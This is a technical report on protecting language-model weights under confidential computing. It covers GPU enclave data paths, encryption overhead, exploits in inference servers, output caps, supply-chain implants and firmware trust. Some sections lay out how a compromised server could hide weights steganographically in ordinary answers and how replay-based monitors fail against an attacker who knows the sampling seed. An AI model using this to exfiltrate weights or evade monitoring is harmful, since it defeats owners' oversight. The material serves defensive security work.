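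Without confidential mode, a network card can read GPU memory directly, using GPUDirect RDMA. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. The session keys protect the first and last steps. The owner's software must encrypt the network step, for example with TLS or IPsec, which encrypts all traffic between two machines.

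The detour greatly slows data transfer. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones, and earlier research in which IPsec added up to 90 per cent overhead. An owner under pressure to improve speed may be tempted to leave the network unencrypted.

The safest arrangement is for each server to download the encrypted file and obtain *K* with its own attestation, so plaintext weights don't need to cross the network. If one server instead decrypts the weights and sends them to the others over attested TLS, a thief who diverts that connection receives the weights, even if the key service wrapped *K* carefully. The intermediate results need encryption in either case.

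Newer systems extend the protected area from a server to a rack. *CloakLM* names NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects all the GPUs in a rack by NVLink, as the largest protected domain. It takes this claim from NVIDIA's product page. Traffic that leaves the rack still needs separate encryption.

A set of standards known as Trusted I/O would remove the staging buffer. The hardware encrypts the PCIe link itself, and an approved device can read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Programmers would no longer have to protect each data path separately, the approach that led to the gaps on the H100. But a malicious or faulty device could do more harm once the virtual machine had accepted it. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues cite driver notes in which both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers.

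### What the encryption costs

None of this protection helps if the owner turns it off to save money. Published estimates of how much it reduces the server's output range from almost nothing to more than a third, mainly because they are for different workloads.

| Source | Hardware and workload | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% of throughput |
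| The same | The same, with answers of 256 tokens | 14% of throughput |
| The same | One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified serving software | 34–39% of throughput |
| The same | One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, modified serving software | Under 1% of throughput in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 4–8% of throughput |
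| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPUs with no GPU, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% of throughput, up to 20% extra latency |

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal, but only two of its 14 throughput results reached that level. The average loss was 4.9% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. These losses are still small and broadly agree with the results of the B200 benchmark from the company Confidential.ai.

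*CloakLM* gives a higher figure, a latency overhead of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and says that this limits the use of confidential computing. It did not measure the overhead itself but cites Chrapek and colleagues and a 2024 study of the H100 by Tan and Mi. Chrapek and colleagues' 20 per cent is for models running entirely on CPUs, so it is weak evidence of the overhead on a Blackwell server.

The largest slowdowns in the benchmark came from the serving software. Normally, the server copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy unless the software gives the copying to a separate thread. Each batch of work sent to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 batches for each step of the answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to the step. Combining the batches removes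 most of that delay.

Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. On the B200, encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 per cent, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Most of the slowdown occurs while the GPUs process the prompt, so it matters less when answers are long. Using fewer GPUs also helps. With four B200s instead of eight, the loss fell to 1.5 per cent, and the service kept 94 per cent of its throughput. The example model would need quantization to run on four B200s, because its 16-bit weights alone need at least six.

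Running inside a TEE slows training more than inference because the GPUs exchange more data during training. Training on eight B200s took 11 to 13 per cent longer with 16-bit numbers, and 24 per cent longer in a test with 8-bit numbers.

Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode, but it happens only at start-up. Depending on the test, the B200 received data at 3.5 to about 10 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without encryption. At those rates, each GPU in the example would take 13 to 36 seconds to receive its 125 GB, instead of about 2.4 seconds.

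These differences affect how many servers the owner has to buy. A service that needs 100 servers without encryption would need 104 if encryption cut throughput by 3.6 per cent, but 164 if it cut throughput by 39 per cent. An owner who measures the larger loss should update the serving software and measure again before deciding against confidential mode. Confidential mode disables the usual performance tools, so engineers investigating the slowdown may want to turn on the GPU's debug mode, but they should do so only with dummy weights.

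### Looking for plaintext on each link

The most useful test covers the CUDA path, which outside researchers could not inspect. The owner can adapt the memory search that checks what the hypervisor can see. In this version, the owner puts the random sequence in a file of dummy weights and searches the staging buffers while a GPU loads the file. The sequence should appear only when the GPU's confidential mode is off.

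Most owners can't tap NVLink, but they can measure its speed. On a Blackwell system, the bandwidth between GPUs should fall noticeably when confidential mode is on. If it doesn't, NVLink encryption may be off. This is indirect evidence, so the owner should also check the configuration in each GPU's attestation.

To check traffic between servers, the owner can record network packets while the service loads and runs the dummy model, then search them for the same sequence. The search would detect weights sent in plaintext but not intermediate results, so the owner should also confirm that every connection between the servers uses encryption.

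The owner can test whether an attacker could divert a key by setting up a relay that terminates the key service's connection and forwards a genuine server's signed attestation report. The key service then releases a dummy key. If the relay can read it, the design relies on the connection to keep the key secret, and the owner should change the design so that the service encrypts the key with the public key in the report.

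## Exploits against the inference server and theft through its answers

Even when every link is encrypted, the owner still lets customers send prompts to the server and receive its answers. A thief can sign up as a customer and send a request that exploits a flaw in the server program. This may let them run their own code inside the TEE, where the weights are in plaintext.

A TEE keeps out the rest of the machine, but the processor decrypts memory for any code running in the confidential virtual machine. A thief who runs code there can read the weights in that memory and retrieve the weights held on the GPUs. NVIDIA says its design for confidential containers, which run cloud applications inside confidential virtual machines, ensures that verified software runs in the enclave, "but it doesn't prevent vulnerabilities within the application".

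The launch measurement does not change after a break-in, so a thief inside the TEE can request a new attestation that contains the approved measurement and the thief's own public key. A key service that checks only the attestation would then send the thief *K*.

### Flaws in Triton, vLLM and SGLang

Researchers found flaws of this kind in three widely used open-source inference servers in 2025 and 2026. The first was NVIDIA's Triton. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud-security company Wiz in August 2025, describes a chain of flaws in the server's Python backend, which runs models written in Python and also supports several other backends. By combining an information leak with a missing access check, a remote attacker without a login could read and change the backend's private memory and, according to Wiz, then take over the server. Wiz lists model theft among the possible results.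 NVIDIA released a fix 81 days after Wiz reported the problem.

In vLLM, the fault was in the handling of images and video. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an error message revealed a memory address, and a decoder taken from another project let an attacker overwrite memory. Together, these let the attacker run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM requires no login by default. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

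One flaw in SGLang could let attackers steal a model's weights without running any code of their own on the server. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six vulnerabilities in SGLang, including this one. It was in two network endpoints that start a transfer of the model's weights to other machines. If the owner had set no API keys (passwords for programs), anyone who could reach the endpoints could make the server send out all its weights. Another vulnerability, in how SGLang loads small add-ons to a model, let an attacker run commands without logging in. No patches existed at the time, and CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with the project's maintainers.

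Confidential computing leaves this route open because the inference server has to hold readable weights even inside a TEE. A confidential virtual machine would not have protected the weights in any of these cases. With Triton and vLLM, the attacker's code would have run inside the TEE, and with SGLang, the approved program would have sent the weights itself. This is an inference from the design, since none of these reports describes a test inside a TEE.

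The usual temporary remedy, keeping the interfaces off untrusted networks, is also weaker on a confidential server. CERT/CC gives this advice to owners of unpatched SGLang servers, but in the example deployment all the server's traffic passes through the host, so an untrusted host operator can reach every port the server opens. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes an optional backup feature that accepts data from the network without a login and can be made to run code. On a private network, an outsider might never reach it, but a dishonest host operator could. The firewall therefore has to be part of the measured image.

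The host can also answer requests that the server sends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that when programs inside the TEE contact the key service, look up internet addresses or set up encrypted connections, they have to parse replies that an attacker may have written.

Such flaws recur in inference servers. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) had appeared in May, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes memory corruption in another part of vLLM that reads customers' input. An owner has to patch quickly and withdraw approval from the old image, but should also design the server assuming that someone will find a flaw before the maintainers do.

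### Keeping requests away from the weights

Removing code from the TEE leaves fewer places for flaws and for a supplier's malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries the program needs, and auditing each one. Based on the reported flaws, a text-only service can leave out video decoders, and a production server can leave out endpoints that load add-ons or send weights to other machines.

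The owner can also put the code that reads requests in a separate confidential virtual machine. That machine would unpack each request, convert the text to token numbers and pass only those numbers to the server with the weights. That server then has little to parse, since it only checks that the list is not too long and that each entry is a whole number within the model's vocabulary. For a model that accepts pictures, the first machine could decode each one into a fixed-size grid of pixels.

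A thief who took over the first machine could read customers' prompts but would need another flaw to reach the weights. The key service can enforce this separation because the first machine runs a different image, whose measurement would not be on the approved list for *K*.

How much this helps depends on the connection between the two parts. Triton's Python backend already ran the model in a separate process, but the attacker could reach memory the two processes shared. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes another flaw in the messaging between Triton's processes. If the two parts exchange only a short list of numbers, an attacker has much less to exploit than with shared memory or a general messaging system.

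If the accelerator obtained *K* directly from the key service, a flaw in the CPU's request handling would expose much less. But the accelerator's software would still have to process the requests, so it would need the same scrutiny.

After start-up, the server that holds the weights needs no general internet access. It only has to exchange data with the machine that reads requests and perhaps send a few logs. The owner can block all other traffic, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a list of permitted destinations may be too broad or go out of date as the program changes.

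A thief who controls the virtual machine's operating system can remove any limit on outbound traffic set inside it. A gateway outside the virtual machine can still enforce the limit, provided the thief doesn't control the gateway or the host. A host operator who exploits the server doesn't need to get data past the gateway, because everything that leaves the virtual machine reaches the host first. Outbound limits therefore protect the weights from a malicious customer but not from a malicious provider.

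### An intruder the host can't see

On an ordinary server, security software on the host can inspect a virtual machine's memory and detect unfamiliar programs. A TEE prevents this inspection, so it also hides a thief's code running inside it. If the image also accepts no logins, the owner's engineers can't look for that code either.

The approved image can include its own monitoring and send reports to the owner, but a thief who controls the operating system may be able to falsify them. The thief could also use the reports to send out stolen data, so the owner should fix their format and size, and treat a missing report as an alarm.

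Some signs of an exploit are visible from outside the virtual machine. A failed exploit may crash the server, and a successful one may cause connections to new destinations or more outbound traffic than the server's answers would produce. Restarting the server from its measured image removes code that exists only in memory, although a thief who still has a working exploit can break in again. The restart also destroys any evidence in memory, so the owner should make sure the outside logs are safe before restarting a suspect server.

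### How long an output cap delays the theft

Weights are much larger than answers, so a cap on outbound traffic can delay a theft long enough for someone to notice it. The time needed is the size of the stolen data divided by the permitted rate. The example file contains 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, which takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

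Suppose the server's legitimate answers total 40 kB/s, about 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, and the owner caps output at that rate. The theft would then take about 289 days even if the thief used the entire allowance, and almost eight years if the thief used only a tenth of it to avoid disrupting the service.

A thief can shorten these times by taking less data.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 40 kB/s |
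|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 16 bits each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 289 days |
| All the weights, 4 bits each | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 23 days | 72 days |
| RAND's effective size | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 9 days | 29 days |
| All the weights, 1.15 bits each | 72 GB | 10 minutes | 7 days | 21 days |
| *K* | 32 bytes | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |

The figure of 1.15 bits comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), in which Brown, Rivera and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters and then repaired it with further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. The paper describes the compression as 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. After the repair, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 54.9 per cent, down from 56.5. Companies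 that compress models for everyday use want to run them immediately, but a thief can take the time to repair them first.

The result may not hold for a much larger model. When the researchers compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to 2.26 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent, though they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. But larger models in the experiments tended to lose less precision at a given level of compression. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might survive compression to 0.1 bits per weight, but they did not test its abilities afterwards. If that worked for the example model, a thief would need to extract only 6.25 GB, which would take less than two days at 40 kB/s.

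An owner should therefore set the cap according to the smallest copy a thief could use. The cap must also cover the combined output of all the servers that hold the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. Even with only 100 servers, each limited to 40 kB/s, a thief could take all 1 TB of the weights in under three days. A total cap only partly solves this, because it has to be high enough for the legitimate answers of all 100 servers.

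Images, sound and video make the problem much worse. Brown and colleagues consider a thief with 200,000 fake accounts who hides data in a tenth of each account's output. The target model has 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters.

| Daily output of each account | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Ten pages of text and one image | 118 days | Under 4 days |

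These times follow from the paper's rough assumptions. The researchers also assume a fixed 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. On that assumption, the text-only theft would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time without compression and 83 per cent with it. The owner can reduce the risk by producing images and sound on separate servers, so the server with the language model's weights sends out only text.

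At least one developer uses such a cap. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It expected eventually to make the limits low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

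Altering the weights to make theft slower has been less successful. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also tried rearranging the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but then found a way to undo much of the rearrangement. A hidden mark in the weights worked better, although it does not prevent theft. It could show which server a stolen copy came from and survived light retraining, but they did not test it against deliberate removal.

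*K* is too short for any of these caps to protect it. The server should load the weights and wipe *K* before it accepts its first request. The key service must also refuse to release *K* again to a server that is already running. Keeping the key service offline between planned starts achieves this. On platforms with measurement registers that software can update after launch, the server can instead record in them that it has finished loading, so that its later attestations no longer satisfy the policy.

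### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If a gateway blocks everything except answers, a thief can still use the answers to carry out the weights. Long strings of numbers would be easy to notice, but steganography, which hides data inside innocent-looking material, is harder to detect. At many points in an answer, several next words would be reasonable, and code that controls the server can choose between them to encode bits of the weights. The thief, as the customer, receives the answers and can decode the bits.

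Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers on a second, trusted server. Inference servers choose each token with the help of random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the trusted server replays the prompt with the same seed, it should arrive at the same tokens, and differences could indicate hidden data. Honest servers also produce some differences, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that checking reduced the usable hidden capacity to less than 0.5 per cent. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. (The paper prints "Gb", but the arithmetic works only for gigabytes.)

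Deciding when to raise an alarm is difficult. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested Rinberg and colleagues' method with an alarm that went off at the first token the method classed as dangerous. This alarm never detected theft by an attacker who did not know the seed, but it went off on every sequence of honest answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so the result is stronger evidence against this simple alarm than against replaying answers.

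The newer method adds up evidence from whole answers. It starts with a score of 1, raises the score when an answer contains more suspicious differences than honest traffic would explain, and lowers it otherwise. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The method is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 per cent, provided the prompts and serving software resemble those used for calibration. In tests on four models, it detected every attack by someone who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

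An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens were almost tied, and differences also occur there without an attack. An owner should assume that a thief who controls the server has the seed, unless another machine chooses the tokens. On one 30-billion-parameter model, such an attack leaked about 0.03 bits per token, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect it within 250 answers.

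At that rate and 10,000 tokens a second, sending the example file would take more than 800 years, and even the 72 GB version would take about 60. But sending *K* would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow leaks can still carry small secrets. Checking answers can therefore make bulk theft impractical, but only if the thief can't obtain *K*.

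The trusted server also needs its own plaintext copy of the weights. It can be easier to protect, since it only has to send an alarm, but it processes the same prompts as the main server and could have the same flaws. It should therefore receive token IDs rather than raw requests and run different software where possible. If the service promises to keep prompts private, the trusted server needs a TEE too.

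### Extracting or imitating a model through its API

A customer can steal information about a model without breaking in, by studying the answers it gives. A TEE does nothing to prevent this because those answers are meant to leave it.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of a production language model through its API. That layer turns an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, into a score for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

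*z* = *Uh*

Here *U* is the final layer's table of weights, with *V* rows and *d* columns. Each set of scores *z* has *V* entries but is a combination of *U*'s *d* columns, so all the sets lie in a space with only *d* dimensions. Someone who collects enough sets can count those dimensions to find *d*, and then work out *U* except for an unknown change of coordinates.

The final layer is a small part of a large model. If the example model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and *d* were 16,000, the layer would contain 1.6 billion weights, about 0.3 per cent of the total. The earlier layers are much harder to recover because their results pass through many non-linear steps before they affect the scores. A January 2026 review of such attacks by Brown and colleagues gave as examples of exact recovery this final layer and a far simpler kind of model attacked in 2016, neither of which comes close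 to all the weights of a large language model.

In imitation, often called distillation, the customer collects many prompts and answers and trains another model to respond in the same way. The new model has its own weights and may have a different architecture. The imitator has to pay for the training, and the new model may lack abilities that the collected answers never showed. Brown and colleagues say that models made this way typically perform significantly worse than the original. The studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about what an imitator could achieve with today's models.

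Extraction and imitation both remain possible under confidential computing, although only extraction yields any of the original weights. The owner can make extraction much harder by returning text without the scores and by not letting customers adjust them. These measures don't stop imitation, which needs only the answers. The owner can also limit how much each customer requests and look for groups of accounts that appear to be collecting training data.

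Confidential inference can make that search harder. If only the TEE can decrypt customers' prompts and answers, the owner can't read them to recognise an imitator. The owner still has evidence such as payment details and the number and timing of requests. The approved program could check for suspicious patterns inside the TEE and report only a warning, but this would add code next to the weights, and customers would have to accept the checks.

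### Rehearsing a break-in

The most direct test assumes that the exploit has already succeeded. The owner loads dummy weights into a test copy of the server and lets a security tester run code inside it. The tester tries to obtain a dummy *K* from memory, request it again from the key service, connect to an unapproved address and send random data as fast as possible. The first three attempts should fail. The data transfer should reach the cap and raise an alarm. The owner then compares the time until someone responds with the shortest relevant time in the table.

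The tester should repeat the attempts from the machine that reads requests, which should never be able to obtain the weights. The tester should also try every network port on the server from the host. Any port that responds but isn't needed for inference is a reason to rebuild the image. The owner should run the same test after each update, since a new version of the serving software may turn on features that were off before.

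## Malicious code and hardware planted in the supply chain

An exploit needs a flaw in the approved server program, but a thief who can change that program before the owner approves it doesn't have to find one. The thief could also tamper with something beneath the program, such as the processor's firmware or the chip itself. Software or hardware secretly added to help with the theft is called an implant.

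Whether attestation can detect an implant depends on when the implant enters.

| When the implant enters | Where it could be | What the attestation reports | What the key service does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the owner records the measurement | Source code, a library, the compiler, the build server | The approved measurement | Releases *K* |
| After the owner records the measurement | The stored image, or a driver in it | A different measurement | Refuses |
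| Below the measurement | Firmware, the chip's design, the manufacturer's signing keys | Possibly a false measurement | Can't tell |

### Changes made after approval

A dishonest host operator could replace the GPU driver in the stored image with one that copies the weights. On an ordinary virtual machine, the altered driver would run and the operator would get the weights. With the TEE, the altered image has a different measurement, so the key service does not release *K*. Confidential computing closes this route as long as the policy lists exact measurements, the processor reports measurements accurately, and the measurement covers all the code that runs.

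The last condition fails if the server downloads code after launch, for example by installing packages at start-up. Some platforms can record such additions in a register. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, gives the rule used by the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*)

Here *R* is the register's value, *H* is a hash function, *m* is the measurement of the added code, and ‖ means joining the two values. Software can add an entry but can't remove an earlier one. This helps only if the key service checks the register, and that check doesn't cover code that arrives after *K* is released. Putting everything in the image and blocking later downloads is simpler.

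### A poisoned library in an approved image

Attestation can't show whether the owner should have approved the image. Malicious code could get into an image through a package such as Xinference, an open-source program for serving AI models. In April 2026, three versions of Xinference containing code that stole passwords and keys appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and the maintainers withdrew them the same day. OSV's *Malicious code in xinference (PyPI)* (2026) says that someone first used a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, to steal secrets from its build machine. According to OX Security (2026), a commit from the project's automated account then added the malicious code to the source.

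Whenever a program loaded the package, the code ran in a hidden process, searched the machine for credentials, and uploaded them to the attacker's server (Satou, 2026, *TeamPCP strikes again*). It did not take model weights.

In the example deployment, a thief could use the same method to steal *K*:

1. The thief adds code to a library that the inference server needs. The owner's build server downloads the new version and packs it into the image.
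2. The library still does its normal job, so the tests pass. The owner approves the image and adds its measurement to the list.
3. The host starts the image on a genuine chip with current firmware. The attestation reports the approved measurement.
4. The key service runs all its checks, finds nothing wrong and releases *K*.
5. The library runs in the same process as the server. It reads *K* from memory and sends it to the thief, who opens a copy of the encrypted file.

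The TEE has worked correctly at every step, but the library still exposes the weights, just as it would on an ordinary server. Confidential computing therefore leaves this route open.

The actual Xinference code would probably have failed in this deployment. It ran as soon as the package loaded, most likely before *K* arrived, and a strict firewall would have blocked its upload. It also relied on curl, a common file-transfer program that a minimal image can leave out. But a thief who knew the design could make the code wait for *K*, and the Python interpreter it started can send data without curl. The code already searched environment variables and files ending in ".key", where a carelessly written server program might store *K*.

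### Other attacks on machine-learning packages

An earlier attack of this kind affected PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In December 2022, people who installed its test builds on Linux could also receive a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch had a genuine package of that name on its own index, but the installer downloaded the copy that an attacker had put on PyPI instead. The malicious package sent out files through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, so a firewall that blocks web traffic but allows unrestricted DNS lookups would still let *K* out.

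In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that had exposed a publishing token. The versions were available for 46 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports 46,996 downloads in that time. A malicious version of a package from the communications company Telnyx followed three days later (Akamai, 2026).

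An owner can reduce this risk by fixing the exact version and hash of every library, so that a new version can't enter the image without a recorded change. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says this kept the malicious packages out of its official container image. By contrast, 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had version rules that would have allowed a malicious release to be installed.

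Pinning a dependency to one version doesn't help if that version is malicious. LiteLLM introduced a new release pipeline after the March attack, but in October attackers compromised its release process again. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) of LiteLLM report that the attackers pushed a malicious version to PyPI and LiteLLM's container image registry. Waiting a few days before adopting a new version would have avoided the short-lived releases of March and April, but it delays urgent security fixes. The owner could exempt those fixes from the wait and have someone review them more closely.

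Training machines face the same threat, and they may hold the weights in plaintext. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pytorch-Lightning package* includes an April 2026 notice that malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, contained code that collected credentials. Similar code could take the weights directly from a training machine outside a TEE.

### Rebuilding the image and reading its source

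Malicious code can enter at the build server even if the source code is clean. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this server an especially valuable target because it produces the program that handles plaintext weights. They recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce an identical image. A second party can then build the image separately and compare the results.

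Every step of the build has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging it for the TEE, because even a harmless difference, such as the time of the build, would change the final measurement. If an exact match is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using software to compare the compiled program with its source. That comparison needs expert judgment, whereas anyone can check whether two hashes match.

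Rebuilding and source review catch different implants.

| Where the implant is | Does an independent rebuild expose it? | Does a source review expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's build server | Yes | No |
| A library package that differs from its public source | Yes, if the rebuild starts from that source | No |
| A library's public source | No | Yes, if a reviewer reads and understands it |
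| A compiler that both builders use | No | No |
| A closed program supplied by a manufacturer | No | No |

The LiteLLM and Xinference attacks illustrate the second and third rows. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that the malicious March versions had no matching releases in LiteLLM's source repository. An owner who built the library from the published source would have avoided them. But the malicious Xinference code was in the project's source, so a rebuild would have reproduced it. A reviewer had a good chance of noticing it because it was a block of encoded text in a file that normally only loads the package.

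An independent rebuild is less useful if both builders start with the same compromised tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk that showed developers downloading tools for building SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, which let an attacker on the network replace the tools. They also warn that a saved template for a build machine may already contain malware. The second builder should therefore set up a clean machine and obtain the tools separately. To test the compiler, that builder can compile the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the image.

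The main limit on source review is the amount of code. A reviewer might read every line of a small program that loads and runs a model, but probably can't do the same for all of PyTorch and Linux. A minimal image contains less code to review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that one well-designed loader can serve many models and may rarely need changes, which gives reviewers more time for each change. Even careful reviewers can miss a planted flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.

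Some of the code, such as NVIDIA's CUDA software, is closed-source, so the owner can't review or rebuild it. The owner can require a specific hash, which ensures that every server runs the same version, but has to trust NVIDIA about what that version does.

### Public logs of approved images

A public log can make it harder to secretly approve a malicious image. Unmitigated Risk describes how Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests on its own servers. Apple publishes every production build to the log, and a customer's device communicates only with servers whose attested measurements appear in the log.

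A key service could apply the same rule to *K*. An attacker who wanted a special image for one server would then have to publish its measurement, and the owner's staff or outside researchers could notice it. The loader contains no secrets, so its source code can be public too.

A log alone doesn't stop the theft because, as with a policy edit, the thief could have *K* before anyone notices the change. The key service should therefore wait, perhaps for a day, before it accepts a newly published measurement, and someone has to examine each entry during that time. Reviewers can't tell from a hash what the image contains, so the log should link each entry to the source code and to instructions for rebuilding the image.

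### The people who can approve an image

Under confidential computing, host operators and the engineers who used to log in to the server no longer have direct access to the weights. A thief who might have bribed or threatened one of them now has more reason to target someone who can approve an image, because that person can authorize a program that leaks *K*.

A dishonest approver could approve an image with a flaw they already know about, rather than add obviously malicious code, and later call it an oversight. A thief could also take over an honest developer's computer and slip code into a change that the developer submits under their own name.

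Requiring several people to sign each image makes both attacks harder. But the signatures add little if every signer gets the hash from the same build server, because a thief who controls that server can deceive them all. At least two signers should get the hash from separate rebuilds, and someone other than the author should review the source code. The key service should count people rather than accounts, so that one employee with two accounts can't sign twice.

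Several signers can still miss the same flaw, and a determined thief may be able to bribe or threaten more than one of them. If the rules also let one engineer approve an urgent security fix, a thief has to compromise only that engineer and wait for an emergency. For a model whose theft would do lasting harm, the owner should keep the service offline until enough signers are available to approve the fix.

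### What the owner takes on trust from manufacturers

None of these precautions protects against an implant in the hardware or firmware that produces the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider two ways an attacker could plant one: altering the source code inside the manufacturer's systems, or tampering with a component before it reaches the data centre.

Gu and colleagues report that a small security processor on NVIDIA's H100 verifies NVIDIA's signature on key firmware before the GPU runs it. This stops a host operator from installing its own firmware, but it can't protect the weights' owner from a malicious version that NVIDIA has signed. Most of the firmware is closed, and the researchers could not confirm which processor prepares the GPU's attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different ones. They say the difference doesn't affect security, since both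 processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU.

| What the owner relies on | What could go wrong | What the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | An implant in the source, or a stolen signing key | The version and signature |
| The identity key placed in each chip at the factory | Someone kept a copy | Whether the manufacturer has revoked the certificate |
| The manufacturer's verification service | The service approves false evidence | The evidence itself, using separate software |
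| The chip's design | A hidden function | Very little |

An owner who verifies GPU evidence with separate software no longer depends on the manufacturer's verification service. The software still needs the manufacturer's root certificate and a list of correct firmware measurements. Unmitigated Risk says that few vendors publish these measurements for every release, although standards for doing so exist. It adds that if a cloud provider both runs the TEE and verifies its attestation, the customer still has to trust that provider. Intel offers a verification service independent of the cloud provider, but customers who use it must still trust the chip's manufacturer.

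CPUs raise the same problem. Much of what a processor does depends on its updatable microcode. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) say in *CustomProcessingUnit* that manufacturers keep its details confidential, which prevents independent audits. Even companies that distribute microcode may know little about it. The Linux company Red Hat says in its notice *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility" into the closed files that vendors supply.

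A secret built into a chip may also leak long after manufacture. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 Mark Ermolov extracted an Intel root key from a Gemini Lake processor. The key protects data that SGX enclaves store, and no update can replace it because it is set in the hardware. Gemini Lake is a low-power consumer chip, and nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

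### A forged update for AMD processors

AMD signs each microcode update for its processors, which are supposed to reject any update without a valid signature. Google's researchers found a flaw, CVE-2024-56161, that let them make updates the processors would accept as AMD's. The flaw appears to have been an accident, but an attacker who could alter AMD's design might plant a similar one.

Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, reproduces Google's advisory and, in a later message, its explanation. To verify a signature, a processor first reduces the update to a short hash. A secure hash function makes it impractical to find two updates with the same hash. AMD had instead used CMAC, which is secure only against people who don't know its key. CMAC works through a message in blocks. In simplified form, with *b*<sub>*i*</sub> as the next block and *E*<sub>*k*</sub>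 as encryption under the key *k*, it computes

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *E*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ⊕ *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Anyone who knows *k* can reverse the encryption. They can therefore change part of the message and calculate another block that cancels the effect of the change, so the final hash stays the same.

Every processor needs the key *k* to check updates, so extracting it from one chip exposes every chip that uses the same key. Solar Designer quotes the researchers' finding that AMD's chips from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4 used an example key from a public NIST document. With that key, the researchers could create a new public key with the same hash as AMD's, and updates that matched a genuine signature.

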